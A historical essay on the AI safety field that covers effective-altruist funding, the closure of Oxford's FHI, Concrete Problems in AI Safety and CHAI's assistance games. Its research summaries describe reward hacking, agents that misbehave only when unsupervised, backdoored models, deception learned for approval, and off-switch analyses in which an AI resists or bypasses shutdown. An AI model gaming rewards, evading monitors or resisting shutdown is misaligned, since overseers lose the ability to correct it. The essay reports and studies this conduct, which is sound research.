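Effective altruists came to AI by comparing causes. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI and a founder of the movement, had shown in a 2013 paper that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude. A donor who chose carelessly could lose 99% of the good the money might have done. Effective altruists applied the same thinking to whole causes, and usually judged them by importance, tractability and neglectedness. One can write these criteria as factors in a product:

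good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

An extra $1 million increases the resources of a field that receives $10 million a year by 10%, and those of a field that receives $10 billion by 0.01%. If the two fields are equally important and tractable, the money does a thousand times as much good in the smaller one. AI safety scored very well on neglectedness because hardly anybody funded it. But a field may be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, and the tractability of AI safety was much harder to judge.

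Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. After criticising the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky assumed that AI experts had good reasons not to worry, perhaps including his own distinction between tools and agents. He changed his mind after getting to know machine learning researchers, seeing how they received *Superintelligence* and hearing reports from Puerto Rico. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

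In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky rated the cause extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability, and made it a major priority. He wrote on Open Philanthropy's website that he had once considered it a "strange preoccupation" of effective altruists.

Taillandier and colleagues think the decision rested more on intuition like an investor's than on measurement. Open Philanthropy's own staff considered expert surveys and extrapolation unreliable guides to future breakthroughs in AI, and they had no evidence comparable to a malaria trial. The change also caused tension within the movement. One Open Philanthropy researcher said the leaders' growing interest in existential risk could seem out of touch with other effective altruists, many of whom had joined to fight poverty.

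### The grants of 2017

The largest early grant went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory trying to build advanced AI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving it $30 million over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this influence. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, an organisation at the front of the field would matter far more than one that only studied risks.

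The same announcement disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were also Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Benjamin Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman thought OpenAI's real gain was an endorsement as a safety project.

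Effective altruists still disagree about the grant. Critics say it helped OpenAI succeed and so brought forward AI progress and its risks. Campos and Schiff report the defenders' reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the board seat brought some influence over safety. These two defences are in tension, because if OpenAI had little need for the money, the grant did less harm but also gave OpenAI less reason to listen. There is little public evidence about what Karnofsky achieved. A commenter in the forum discussion *what happened to the openphil openai board seat* credits him with encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but adds that influence on a board is hard to demonstrate.

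Open Philanthropy changed its earlier judgement of MIRI gradually. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. In October 2017 it awarded $3.75 million over three years, enough to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. It remained sceptical of the research as a whole, but now saw a nontrivial chance that it would be extremely valuable. It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI, since it had made other grants in the field.

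One grant of $2.4 million went to machine learning researchers in Montreal. According to Open Philanthropy, $1.6 million of it was for Bengio and his colleagues, and the rest was for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University.

| Year | Recipient | Open Philanthropy grant |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million |
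| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million |
| 2017 | FHI | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | FHI | £13.3 million |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7.7 million |

The recipients were now one group by funding, but they had little in common intellectually. MIRI's theorists doubted that machine-learning systems could be made safe, OpenAI was building such systems, and the Montreal professors belonged to the academic mainstream.

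### The closure of the Oxford institute

The 2018 grant drew on what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) grew to about 40 staff, but never spent much of the money. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021, and many junior researchers went elsewhere. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

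In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Staff had counted 308 emails about moving one small grant into FHI's account after the donor and the university had approved it. Sandberg also admits that FHI neglected university politics, misjudged how its messages would come across and kept an informal structure for too long. Other former members are harsher. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom's management.

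In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. That August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere.

The university has said very little about why it closed FHI. In a statement that Ough reprints, it says that it regularly reviews "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and recognises FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom says that officials told him the university lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him. The faculty's rules probably do not fully explain the closure, because the Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in a more conventional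 academic style, worked under the same faculty and outlived FHI.

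## Accident research in machine learning and the adoption of the name "AI safety", 2014 to 2020

A second group of researchers came to AI safety by studying how ordinary machine learning systems fail. They ask why a program that did well in testing goes wrong in use, and how its makers could find the problem before somebody gets hurt. A hospital that relies on software to read scans needs an answer even if superintelligence is far off, so people who reject Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's whole argument can still do this work.

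### Older work on accidents

Engineers had studied accidents in aircraft, power stations and weapons for decades before anyone applied their methods to learned systems. They learned to address safety early in a design. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) cites a report for the US Department of Defense which found that designers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. Engineers also learned that proof can sometimes supplement testing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) mentions researchers who formally verified the collision avoidance system for American aircraft.

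These methods work poorly for machine learning. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, so when it fails they can usually find and correct the faulty lines. A neural network's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can identify a single one that makes it misread a stop sign.

Several groups within machine learning had each worked on part of the problem. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Specialists in safe reinforcement learning changed what the program maximises, for instance by having it improve its worst result instead of its average one. Statisticians studied what happens when a system is used on data that differ from the data it learned from. Around 2014, researchers in image recognition showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network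 misclassify a picture. In 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had already suggested that their colleagues try to formalise Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being.

When Dario Amodei, then at Google, looked for earlier work on such failures, he found a fair amount, but it was scattered among groups that had little to do with one another. Much of it was older than the recent advances in neural networks.

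### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, Amodei and Chris Olah, also at Google, published a paper with Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané that tried to bring this work together. They defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. This definition excludes deliberate misuse, as well as privacy and fairness, which they supported as separate lines of research.

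"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designers may have given the system the wrong objective. They may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. Or the objective may be correct and the harm may come from how the system learns. The paper groups its five problems under these three headings and illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

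The first problem is negative side effects. Suppose the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. It will probably knock the vase over, because its reward does not depend on the vase. The designers can add a penalty for broken vases, but they cannot list everything else in the building that the robot might damage.

A general penalty for changing the environment is hard to define. If a robot is penalized for any difference between a room and its original state, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. The penalty could instead compare the room with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. Amodei and colleagues also considered limiting the robot's influence, using a measure called empowerment that reflects how precisely an agent can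 control what happens next. This measure doesn't account for how much a choice matters. A button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as a single bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it.

Reward hacking, the second problem, is collecting the reward without doing what the designers wanted. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess could switch off its camera. If the designers reward it for using bleach, because using more bleach usually goes with a cleaner office, it could pour the bleach down the drain. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. There were already real examples, including one in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time and got a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

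Amodei and colleagues argued that these cases were not just the result of careless design. They had general causes, such as the fact that a robot only observes part of its surroundings, so general remedies might exist. They suggested a version of the tripwires that Jaan Tallinn had discussed with Karnofsky in 2011. Designers would deliberately leave a tempting loophole in the reward and stop the robot if it exploited the loophole. They admitted that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it and do harm in some less obvious way.

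The third problem is scalable oversight. The designers may really care about how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for hours, but nobody can do that after every practice run. The robot must therefore learn from signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments in which an agent sees its true reward in, say, 10% of its attempts, while the experimenters judge it on all of them. To do well, it has to learn which easily checked signs predict the true reward. Such judgements can be subtle. Amodei later gave the example of a concert ticket lying on a desk, which is rubbish only if the concert has already happened.

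Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without making dangerous mistakes. A robot that has never encountered an electrical socket might try to clean one with a wet mop. Engineers who trained robot helicopters had dealt with this problem by programming the machine to climb whenever it came too close to the ground. That approach works if engineers can list the dangers in advance, which is much harder for a system that runs a power grid. A more general method lets the machine experiment only where it could still recover. A helicopter may try a dive as long as a trusted control program could pull it out in time.

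The last problem, distributional shift, arises when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training. The robot may have learned on factory floors to use harsh chemicals that would ruin an office. A learned system can perform poorly in new conditions, and it is often just as confident when it is wrong. Amodei had seen speech recognisers do very well on clear recordings of American speakers but terribly on accented or noisy speech.

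One standard correction gives different weights to the training examples. If *p₀(x)* is how common an input *x* was in training and *p\*(x)* is how common it is in use, each example counts

*p\*(x) ÷ p₀(x)*

times. Suppose that 1% of the training recordings were noisy, but half of those in use are. Each noisy recording then counts 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50 times, and each clean one about half a time. The result depends heavily on a few noisy recordings, and if the training data contained none, there is nothing to reweight. The method also assumes that the correct answer for a given input is the same in both settings, which nobody can check without correct answers from the new one.

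Some of the five problems had been studied much more than others. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied, and distributional shift had a large literature in statistics and econometrics. Much less work existed on side effects and reward hacking, and some of it came from the first lineage. Stuart Armstrong of FHI had written about "reduced impact" in 2012, and MIRI was among those that had studied wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its own reward. The agenda therefore combined two bodies of work, although Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's contribution as more philosophical than their own.

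### Specification, robustness and assurance

Researchers at DeepMind soon turned several of these problems into tests. Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) built the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small computer games in which an agent moves around a grid. The agent learns from a reward, while the experimenters keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that reflects what they want. Games in which the reward and the hidden score differ test specification, which is whether the agent behaves as intended despite a wrong reward. Games in which they agree test robustness, which is whether the agent can cope with difficult conditions.

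In one of the specification games, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a shortcut, but is only sometimes present. The hidden score deducts points for the shortcut whether or not the supervisor is there. An agent that takes the shortcut only when unsupervised therefore earns the highest possible reward but a poor hidden score. Two leading learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, did not solve the games satisfactorily.

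In 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers added a third category, assurance, which covers the tools people use to understand and control a running system. They also distinguished what designers wish for, what they write down, and what the system does. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which these differed widely. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race but rewarded it for points. It got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and colliding with other boats.

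The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University also used DeepMind's three categories in an introduction to AI safety. CSET explained the need for such research by comparing machine learning systems with aircraft. Nobody can yet guarantee that a machine learning system has an extremely low chance of failure, as builders can for aircraft. The comparison does not depend on any assumption about machines more intelligent than people.

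### *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*

By 2021 large language models had changed what researchers expected to go wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Schulman and Steinhardt from the 2016 paper, divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. They defined machine learning safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from events that are individually rare but a system will eventually encounter. A driverless car, for instance, has to recognise a stop sign but ignore one printed on a shirt.

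Monitoring received far more attention than it had in 2016. One aim is calibration, which helps people know when to overrule a system. When a calibrated system gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Another aim is to find hidden behaviour. Someone who tampers with a face recognition system's training data could make it open the door to anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery, and ordinary tests would show nothing wrong. Models had also acquired abilities nobody had planned. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, learned some arithmetic without explicit training as its developers made it larger.

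Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that a model trained to win human approval might learn to deceive people, because deception can earn approval. They cited precedents for a concern similar to Yudkowsky's earlier worry about a machine that behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. In one experiment, simple digital organisms had evolved to "play dead" while a monitor was watching them, and Volkswagen had built cars that evaded emissions tests.

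Alignment, MIRI's name for the whole problem, became one of four parts. Systemic safety was new, and covered using machine learning to defend computer networks and to help institutions make better decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues included it because a well-designed system can still do harm if somebody hacks it or a careless organisation runs it. They also doubted that companies would take enough care under competitive pressure. Boeing, for example, had rushed the 737 MAX to keep up with a rival, and two crashes killed 346 people.

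Their list covers the concerns of people who worry about stop signs and people who worry about machines that seek power, which they mention as a goal that might emerge unintentionally. It doesn't give either group a reason to accept the other's priorities.

### From "Friendly AI" to "existential safety"

The field's names changed even faster than its agendas. MIRI still used "Friendly AI" in drafts of a research agenda in late October 2014, but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Stuart Russell used the phrase "value alignment problem" in an essay that same month. A MIRI employee recalls that Russell suggested the word to the institute, but Russell has denied coining the name. Two other computer scientists had already written about "value alignment" in 2002. MIRI dropped "value" because it considered teaching a machine human values only one part of the problem.

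"Alignment" then spread beyond MIRI. Christiano renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment", and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened in July 2018.

The name "AI safety" came into wide use from about 2015. In June 2016 Amodei and colleagues wrote that public discussions often used the term to mean preventing accidents. Some people disliked the name because it makes safety sound optional. Russell liked to point out that civil engineers do not talk about building "bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team at DeepMind, made a similar comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours and regarded work on robustness as a normal part of designing AI.

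Others wanted a name that excluded ordinary accidents. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) wrote of the "emerging field of AGI safety" in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual tasks that people can, so the name excludes today's driverless cars.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, went further and named the outcome they wanted to prevent. They argued that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten human existence, so making them safe was a different task from existential safety, though the two could overlap. A method that prevents crashes in driverless cars might also work on much more powerful systems, but if it doesn't, its early success could give people a false sense of security. They also thought unfairness and lack of accountability,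 which people often did not count as safety problems, could come to threaten human survival if AI affected the world much more, because more would then depend on how well people governed it.

The meaning of "alignment" later broadened too. GPT-3 could translate a list of fruit into French, but only if the user typed the beginning of such a list for it to continue, because its developers had trained it to predict text. To make models follow instructions, companies used techniques from alignment research. Krueger recounts in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that AI researchers then began to use "alignment" for getting a language model to do what they wanted. This use blurs a distinction that mattered to those who introduced the word, between a model that lacks the ability to do a task and one that is trying to do something else.

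### Was the broad name a tactic?

In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026), Krueger claims that people worried about extinction adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable. He thinks they did this by broadening the subject to include problems such as preventing driverless cars from crashing, and he gives *Concrete Problems* (2016) as an example. Krueger was close to these events, and *Concrete Problems* thanks him for detailed feedback. But he presents this as his own interpretation, and cites nobody who admitted to choosing the name for this reason.

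The authors had ties to people worried about extinction. Karnofsky (2016), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, disclosed that four of them were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. He recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to judge how tractable the risks from advanced AI were. According to Open Philanthropy, Amodei and Steinhardt had joined him in discussing strategy with MIRI in 2013. A Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano's part of the work.

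*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was also meant to make the subject sound less speculative. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper cites *Superintelligence* but says that accidents can be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk at length. One reason they gave was that authors found it easier to explain their work through smaller and more concrete problems.

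The change of tone worked. In Conn's *Transcript* (2016) of a podcast for the Future of Life Institute, Amodei recalls headlines such as "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns". Etzioni, by then a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, said of the authors, "These are the right people asking the right questions." People on the other side of that dispute also approved. A MIRI newsletter on the institute's website called the agenda "very promising".

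Amodei gave a different explanation on the podcast, saying that his interest in safety began with brittle speech recognisers and grew after Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but believed that researchers should for now study systems they could build and test. An experiment can show that a suspected problem is real, or that only part of it is, and the next experiment can build on that result. He expected such work to help with Bostrom's scenarios too, and called his disagreement with the people who worried about them "more tactical".

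Amodei was open about his long-term concern. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he feared that people would have too little practice in specifying complicated goals by the time somebody built AGI, and he wanted them to start practicing on current systems. He also thought that safety research should be worth doing even for someone who never considered the long term. His later work on language models suggests that he meant this. If so, the driverless cars were more than a disguise, because he expected to learn something from them. This does not refute Krueger's account, since Amodei could have believed in the research method and also been glad that it sounded respectable.

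Yarin Gal is a harder case for Krueger's theory. *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, the opening chapter of his 2016 doctoral thesis, has a section on AI safety that never mentions extinction. Gal studied how to estimate a neural network's uncertainty. He asked what a website that identifies dog breeds from photographs should do when somebody uploads a picture of a cat. An ordinary network may confidently name a breed. Gal and his supervisor Zoubin Ghahramani had found that one could estimate uncertainty by running the same network many times, switching off a different random selection of its units each time, and measuring how much the answers varied.

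Gal had in mind uses where a confident mistake could kill someone or wreck an economy, such as cancer diagnosis, driving and high-speed trading. One assisted driving system had failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry's trailer from a bright sky, and the car's driver died. If the system had reported its uncertainty, it could have prompted the driver to take over. Gal placed this under "the umbrella field of AI safety", and said his interpretation was "rather different" from that of researchers like Amodei, who mostly studied reinforcement learning.

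Gal expressed no fear of extinction, so he was not using the new name to make such a fear respectable. His research also predated his use of the name, and *Concrete Problems* cites his earlier paper with Ghahramani as a possible tool for safe exploration. Krueger's theory can explain why some people wanted a broad name and why Gal found one ready to use in 2016, but it cannot explain the research that he and others described with it, which they had their own reasons to do. When Innovators Under 35 honoured Gal, its citation, *Yarin Gal* (2019), was about preventing fatal errors in cars and hospitals.

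## University alignment groups and the idea of human-compatible AI, 2016 to 2026

Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016, two months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. He and Peter Norvig had written the standard AI textbook, so critics could hardly claim that he didn't understand the field. The LA Times report on the launch, *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (2016), mentions warnings that AI might overthrow humanity, but adds that experts saw this "nowhere on the horizon".

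Russell thought the danger came from the way AI researchers had long defined their task, rather than from the evil robots of science fiction. The task was to give a machine an objective and have it pursue that objective as well as possible. A household robot told to clean the bath might use a white dress as a rag, because nobody told it that a clean dress matters more than a clean bath. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made much the same argument about goals, but Russell's version doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and it treats the problem as a flaw in the textbook definition of AI that researchers could try to fix. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what these are and learn about them from what people do.

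Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused than Russell on the risks of advanced AI, and it expected the centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and work on it. It gave CHAI a 50% chance of spending at least $2 million a year and having a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers within two years. Effective altruists were never Russell's only backers. He also had smaller sums from the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and DARPA, the American defence research agency.

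### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

An ordinary reinforcement learner receives a reward and works out how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998, a machine watches a person behave and works out what reward the person seems to be pursuing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described two problems with using this method to give a robot human values. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees things like where the spare beans are kept.

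Their solution was to treat the human and the robot as partners in a game. A hidden quantity, *θ*, represents the human's preferences. The human knows *θ*, while the robot begins with only a probability for each value it might have. At each step *t* both players observe the state of the world, *s*, and choose actions, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ. They then receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), and the world moves to a new state. Together they try to maximise the expected total

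E[ Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*) ]

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although nobody has programmed either of them to do so.

In one example, the human and the robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and each staple 1 − *θ*. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

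Making one of each leads to a total of 51, and making two staples leads to 92 × (1 − *θ*), so she should make one of each whenever *θ* lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes she is just doing what she likes best would misread her, because on that assumption she makes one of each only when *θ* is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 different sets of preferences. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after ones designed only to earn the most reward.

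The game was hard to solve on any realistic scale. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that needed exponentially less computation and allowed for a human who makes mistakes, but experiments for years afterwards involved only a handful of possible goals. Then Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft. It helps a player build a house without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the player has in mind. The program plans ahead like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and also predicts what the player will do next. A simulated player working alone finished about 71% of the house in 200 building actions. Together, the player and the assistant finished about 80%, and the player used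 only 158 building actions. When the assistant built a wall too high and the human removed one extra block, the assistant removed the rest.

Laidlaw and colleagues offer this as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly, so it can earn a high rating by fooling the rater. The Minecraft assistant earns reward only when the building gets closer to the player's design, so it gains nothing by fooling the player. But the researchers could measure progress in Minecraft exactly, by counting the blocks still to place or remove, and nobody has a comparable measure for most of what people want from an AI.

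### The off-switch game

Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, which Russell likes to sum up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal could remove that reason.

In the game, a robot is considering some action and doesn't know how much the action is worth to the human. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means that it proposes the action and waits while the human decides whether to allow it or press the switch. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. A perfectly informed human will allow the action in the first case and press the switch in the second, so the expected values are:

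act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switch off: 0

defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot whose goal is to do what is good for a human never does worse by deferring to that human, if the human is perfectly informed and rational. This is because such a human presses the off switch only when the robot's action would do harm. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm.

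Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever kind of action it is, the value of deferring falls to

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−20) = 6 − 14*e*

For this to be better than switching off, *e* must be below 3/7, or about 43%. The robot can tolerate such an unreliable human because its other options are poor.

A robot that is already confident in its action tolerates much less unreliability in the human's answers. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user, Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice first is worth 40.5. Because asking gains so little, a chance of only about 1.2% that her answer will be misleading is enough to make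 the assistant book without asking. Alice might mislead it by lying or by being mistaken about what she wants.

A robot should sometimes ignore its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. Making a robot as unsure as possible about what people want would not solve the problem either, because the robot would then be useless.

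### Robots that are certain, or wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of its values gains nothing by deferring, which is an obvious objection to their approach. If the robot is sure that an action is worth +10, acting yields 10 and deferring yields 10 × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the chance of human error, so any such chance gives it a reason to bypass the switch. They reply that such overconfidence is a design mistake, and that designers should make a robot as uncertain as its evidence warrants. They add that even a robot with perfect knowledge of a person's preferences may still need an off switch, because the person may know some fact about the world that the robot doesn't.

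Critics at or close to MIRI answered that an off switch is for cases in which the designers have made a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI funded, describes an AI with a 10% chance of having a plus sign where its formula for human reward should have a minus. In half of these cases, the error makes the AI ignore an instruction to shut down and lose 50 points. The average loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points the human could gain at most. A switch that works whatever the AI has concluded fixes the problem, but not if the AI can avoid situations in which anyone could use it.

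*Problem of fully updated deference*, on the explanatory website Arbital, which Yudkowsky co-founded, raises a more general objection. An AI that is unsure what people want could stop them from switching it off, watch them until it has learned all it can, and then act on its conclusions. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2016 that their game did not cover this case, since the robot's only source of information in it is the human's decision.

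Russell and Yudkowsky debated the objection in Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The post's example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and needs people only until it learns the colour. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had initially assigned zero probability to everything else people might want. He also argued that the AI has a reason to ask permission even to keep observing, unless it is sure that observing is harmless. Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop deferring once it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected any learning rule people now know how to write down to settle on something far from human values.

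*Astral Codex Ten* concluded that the dispute depends on whether an AI could form a wrong picture of human preferences that no evidence would correct. The off-switch theorem can't settle this, because it assumes that the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences are sound. Russell's reply is stronger against errors the designers allowed for than against a mistake like the one Carey described, which the AI has no way to suspect.

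CHAI's own researchers later found a problem that arises without any mistake. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows whether its code is old or modern, but neither knows what the other knows. All four combinations are equally likely:

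| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, and the average result is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So even though the assistant has exactly her goals and she is perfectly rational, they do better if it sometimes acts without asking her. It could safely leave every decision to her if it could tell her everything it had observed. That is easy with two kinds of code, but much harder if the assistant has observed far more than anyone has time to hear.

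### The groups that followed

CHAI's research soon spread well beyond assistance games. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) describes how CHAI researchers beat a superhuman Go program with a "silly strategy" that no human player would fall for. CHAI (2022) reported having nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors, and branches at Michigan and Cornell.

Not all of CHAI's students went on to work on AI safety. CHAI (2020) announced that Rohin Shah, who had started the *Alignment Newsletter* as a student, was joining DeepMind, and that Jaime Fernández Fisac and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had accepted professorships at Princeton and MIT. CHAI (2021) listed further moves, including one to the driverless-car company Cruise, and Russell's report added four more. Of the eleven people in these announcements, six went to universities, four went to companies, and one, Adam Gleave, went to FAR.AI,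 a new organisation specialising in AI safety.

Hadfield-Menell now leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, built another group at Berkeley, where his students included Dan Hendrycks. According to his Hertz Foundation profile, Steinhardt's main aim is to make machine learning systems "reliable and aligned with human values". He co-founded and runs Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that makes public tools for understanding and debugging AI systems. His LawZero profile describes Transluce's mission as steering AI "for the public good".

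David Krueger works to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI through both advocacy and technical research, according to *David Krueger*, a profile by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. He led a group at Cambridge before working at the British government's institute, and in 2025 became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal. He also runs Evitable, which Manifund's *David Krueger* calls a "public-facing AI risk non-profit".

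Samuel Bowman led the Alignment Research Group at New York University from 2022 to 2024. In a Future of Life Institute profile, he said that his research group preferred testing and data collection to theory, and that he was interested in harms that might worsen as models became more capable. Bowman now works on technical AI safety at Anthropic, on long-term leave from the university, and in Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* he refers to the time "when I was active at NYU". A university group can depend heavily on one professor, and a frontier company can offer that professor larger models to study.

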